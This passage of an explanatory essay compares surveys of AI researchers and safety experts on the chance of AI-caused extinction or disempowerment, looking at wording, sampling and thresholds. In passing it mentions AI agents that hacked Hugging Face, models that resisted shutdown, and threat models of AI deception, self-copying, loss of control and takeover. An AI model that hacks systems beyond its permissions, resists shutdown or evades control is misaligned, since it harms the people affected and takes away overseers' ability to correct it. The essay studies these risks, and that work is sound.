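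In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the UCL team, answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey refutes the idea that AI researchers are mainly preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is very unlikely, because each person could name only one main worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry more about misinformation because it is already happening.

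The wording also encourages people to report some kind of worry. In Scientific American, Dietterich complained that the ESPAI focused on how much people should worry. The UCL question is worded as if something worries the respondent, and only 1.4% wrote that nothing did. On another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater.

About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Among respondents who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about whether such machines are coming, which is step 1 of the argument.

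The UCL survey isn't obviously more representative than the ESPAI. Its 4,260 responses come to 4.3% of the people the team emailed. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They didn't pay participants, offered the survey only in English, and expect some self-selection. They criticize the ESPAI mainly for asking researchers for forecasts, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. That is a good reason to ask open questions as well, but open questions can't measure how likely researchers think a disaster is.

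### Asking people who work on the danger

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half were between 14% and 50%.

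The median is five times that of the ESPAI, but people rarely become leaders in this field unless they already think the danger is serious. Asking them is a bit like asking people who have bought earthquake insurance how likely an earthquake is. They may well have studied the subject more than their neighbours, but their average answer wouldn't represent what the whole neighbourhood thinks.

One commenter on the results thought the bias went further. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of the group, and then reported what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the answers showed a wide range of views.

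The question also didn't mention AI, so the 25% isn't an estimate of the chance that a superintelligence will take humanity's resources. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and attributed most of the chance to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. When the organisers asked which dangers deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, perhaps because some thought this problem was already less neglected.

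Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only -0.25. Differences in when they expected AGI therefore account for about 6% of the variation in their estimates (the square of the correlation). The rest must come from other disagreements, such as how hard AI will be to control, or from different readings of the question.

### Employers and colleagues

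In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

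The 80% figure may not hold for AI researchers in general because, as Field and colleagues acknowledge, their sample wasn't random. They found the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improving AI, relevant conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewees rarely needed the resource argument to explain their concern. Eighteen said that automated research would make other risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

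The interviews are more useful for explaining why company researchers and academics disagree. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. According to the interviewees, the companies' leaders encourage staff to discuss self-improving AI, but an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former company researcher said people at the companies had watched AI improve and had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress fail. Academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises about AI.

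Selection and money may also contribute. Some interviewees said that people who strongly believe in powerful AI leave universities to work for AI companies. Sceptics pointed out that these companies need investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. But companies also have reason to tell investors and governments that their products are safe, so it isn't clear whether financial interest would raise or lower an employee's estimate of the risk of extinction.

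The large surveys found much less of a divide. In the ESPAI, the median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, and Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. This may be because "industry" in those surveys covers many kinds of company, not just the few that build the most advanced models. It may also be because the interviews were about how fast AI might improve, and people who disagree about that can still give similar odds of disaster. Working for a company in general doesn't seem to change opinions about extinction much, but 25 interviews are too few to measure whether working for one with the most advanced models does.

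### Knowing the arguments

Many researchers who gave opinions on the danger may never have heard the argument for it. Severin Field had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of AI safety and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them must have had other reasons for concern.

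The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining the basic ideas. That would help if unfamiliarity made the experts unconcerned, but concern could easily be what leads to familiarity, since researchers who are already worried are more likely to read about instrumental convergence. Knowing the term is also a poor test of understanding the idea, because many people who have never heard it could work out why a chess robot might resist being switched off.

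Some evidence also suggests that short explanations don't change many minds. When AI Impacts showed members of the public arguments for AI risk, their average estimate of the risk hardly changed. The result may not hold for AI researchers or for people who study the arguments in depth. But people who know the arguments very well still disagree. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without strong government action, while Thorstad has written at length about why he thinks the arguments fail.

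A better test would be to give a random half of a large group of researchers a careful account of the argument and the main objections, then ask both halves for their estimates. If the informed half's median estimate were very different, lack of knowledge would be an important cause of the disagreement.

### How bad, and how soon

Some surveys produce frightening numbers because they count disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Experts estimated the probability of harm only for risks within their expertise.

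The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risk. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. They put misalignment at about 17%. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they lowered those estimates to 12% and 9%.

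But "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. A severe cyberattack could do the same without threatening humanity's survival, so we can learn very little about the risk of extinction from these estimates.

Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates depend heavily on the threshold. Forecasting tournaments that required more than 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The highest is about one-sixtieth of the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities. The threshold probably explains a lot of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because different people took part.

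*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), found that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. A third of respondents expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it.

The main results are easier to compare side by side:

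| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Attendees at the 2026 safety summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or similar harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
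| Respondents to IST | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of people gave at least 5% |

Quoting these figures together as "the experts' estimates of AI risk" confuses an event like a hurricane with the end of human history.

Extinction and disempowerment also need separate estimates. Greenblatt, the researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, has guessed that if AI took over, the chance of literal human extinction would be about 25%. On that guess, someone who thinks a takeover is 40% likely should put extinction from a takeover at 10%, and could truthfully answer 40% to one survey and 10% to another. One attendee at the summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

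Asking experts what concerns them can also give different results from asking them for probabilities. Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Overreliance on AI or unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for expected severity. This may partly reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only within their own fields. But people can also worry most about a risk they don't consider the most severe, which may help explain why the answers to UCL's question about worries and the ESPAI's questions about probabilities seem so different.

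### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total later passed 1,200. The letter says there is a "real risk" of AI developing too fast for people to understand or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't mention extinction, give a probability or call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) described it as careful and slightly vague.

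Its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, so some people inside AI companies are also concerned about losing control of AI. But the signers' views differed. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger wrote more cautiously that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it.

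Stronger warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. According to Common Dreams, Coxon said that many of his colleagues privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The warning is that this could happen within about four years, not that it will, and it includes no probability.

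Others supported him in different terms. Paul Christiano, who has argued that a superintelligence might care slightly about people, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) writes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Such a loss would disempower people, but they might survive it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The newspaper's summary gives no deadline for his estimate. Nanda does not accept every alarming result, since he helped find the more ordinary explanation for why some models resisted shutdown.

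These statements are good evidence of what the speakers believe, but they don't reliably represent the field, because the speakers were not a random sample and most people who disagree stayed silent. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "growing alarm" inside the industry. That may be right, but a series of public warnings could also mean that people who were already alarmed became more willing to speak.

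An open letter has the same problem. Suppose 20,000 people could have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The 1,171 signers would be about 6% of them. Because a letter records only agreement, you couldn't tell whether the other 94% disagreed, hadn't seen it, or were afraid of annoying their employer. When chief scientists sign, their staff may also find it easier to sign than to explain why they haven't. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees at these companies would be a much better test of Coxon's claim about what his colleagues privately fear.

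In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) described a survey, reported in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. It is unclear who conducted the survey, how many people answered, how they were chosen and exactly what the questions said, so we can't tell whether the result describes AI researchers in general or a group that was already worried.

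It also can't show that opinion has shifted since the UCL survey, which asked whether researchers agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". A person can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting development to be slower than it is now, so people could answer the two surveys differently without having changed their minds.

### A mathematician's reply

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, thinks the warnings go far beyond the evidence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible". He mainly criticizes the idea of an AI that keeps improving itself without human help. He accepts that some programs already improve parts of themselves. For example, AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used to train its underlying language model. But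 he argues that improving components under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself.

He compares this to attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists can produce many of a cell's components, but reactions that work separately can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has produced a whole working cell. He also doubts that training an AI towards a given objective could produce something as new as calculus or general relativity. He therefore expects the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future.

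His argument reasonably challenges anyone who is sure of an intelligence explosion by 2030. The comparison with cells is less convincing. Chemists are trying to get a living system started, whereas AI companies already have working systems that do part of the engineering, and people can supply whatever those systems lack. The resource argument also doesn't require self-improvement, since people could build a superintelligence by ordinary research. And an AI wouldn't necessarily need a new calculus to do great harm, since it could hack, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

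Klainerman's objection to "unwarranted certainty" also doesn't apply to the more careful warnings. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. To answer Nanda, Klainerman would have to argue that the chance is much lower than 10%, or that nobody can sensibly put a number on it.

### When everyone answers the same question

Wording and selection can't explain all the disagreement. The 1,321 researchers who answered the ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment were recruited in the same way by the same project, and all read the same wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their estimates ran from 0% to 70%, even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers. It also notes that estimates from superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, differ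 from those of experts in the relevant fields by a factor of about ten.

Kauk put the ESPAI question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their answers agreed far more closely than those of the survey's human respondents. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, and 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. But the models aren't independent experts, because they were trained on much of the same writing. That writing probably included the ESPAI results, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence about the danger, and it could mislead users into thinking that human experts agree too.

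Experts seem to disagree partly about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Field found that the 111 experts he surveyed fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. The resource argument has little force for the first group, because a tool has no goals that resources would help with. For the second, the important question is whether training will give the agent acceptable goals. The two groups could draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment on AI agents, since the first would see a faulty product and the second an early warning.

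A single probability hides why experts disagree. Two researchers could both answer 5%, one because they think superintelligence is very unlikely but would almost certainly be fatal, and the other because they think it is almost certain but would probably be easy to control. They would want governments to do different things. Researchers could separate such views by asking a large random sample for the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The answers would show which premise experts disagree about most, and a later survey could check whether new evidence about it had changed anyone's mind.
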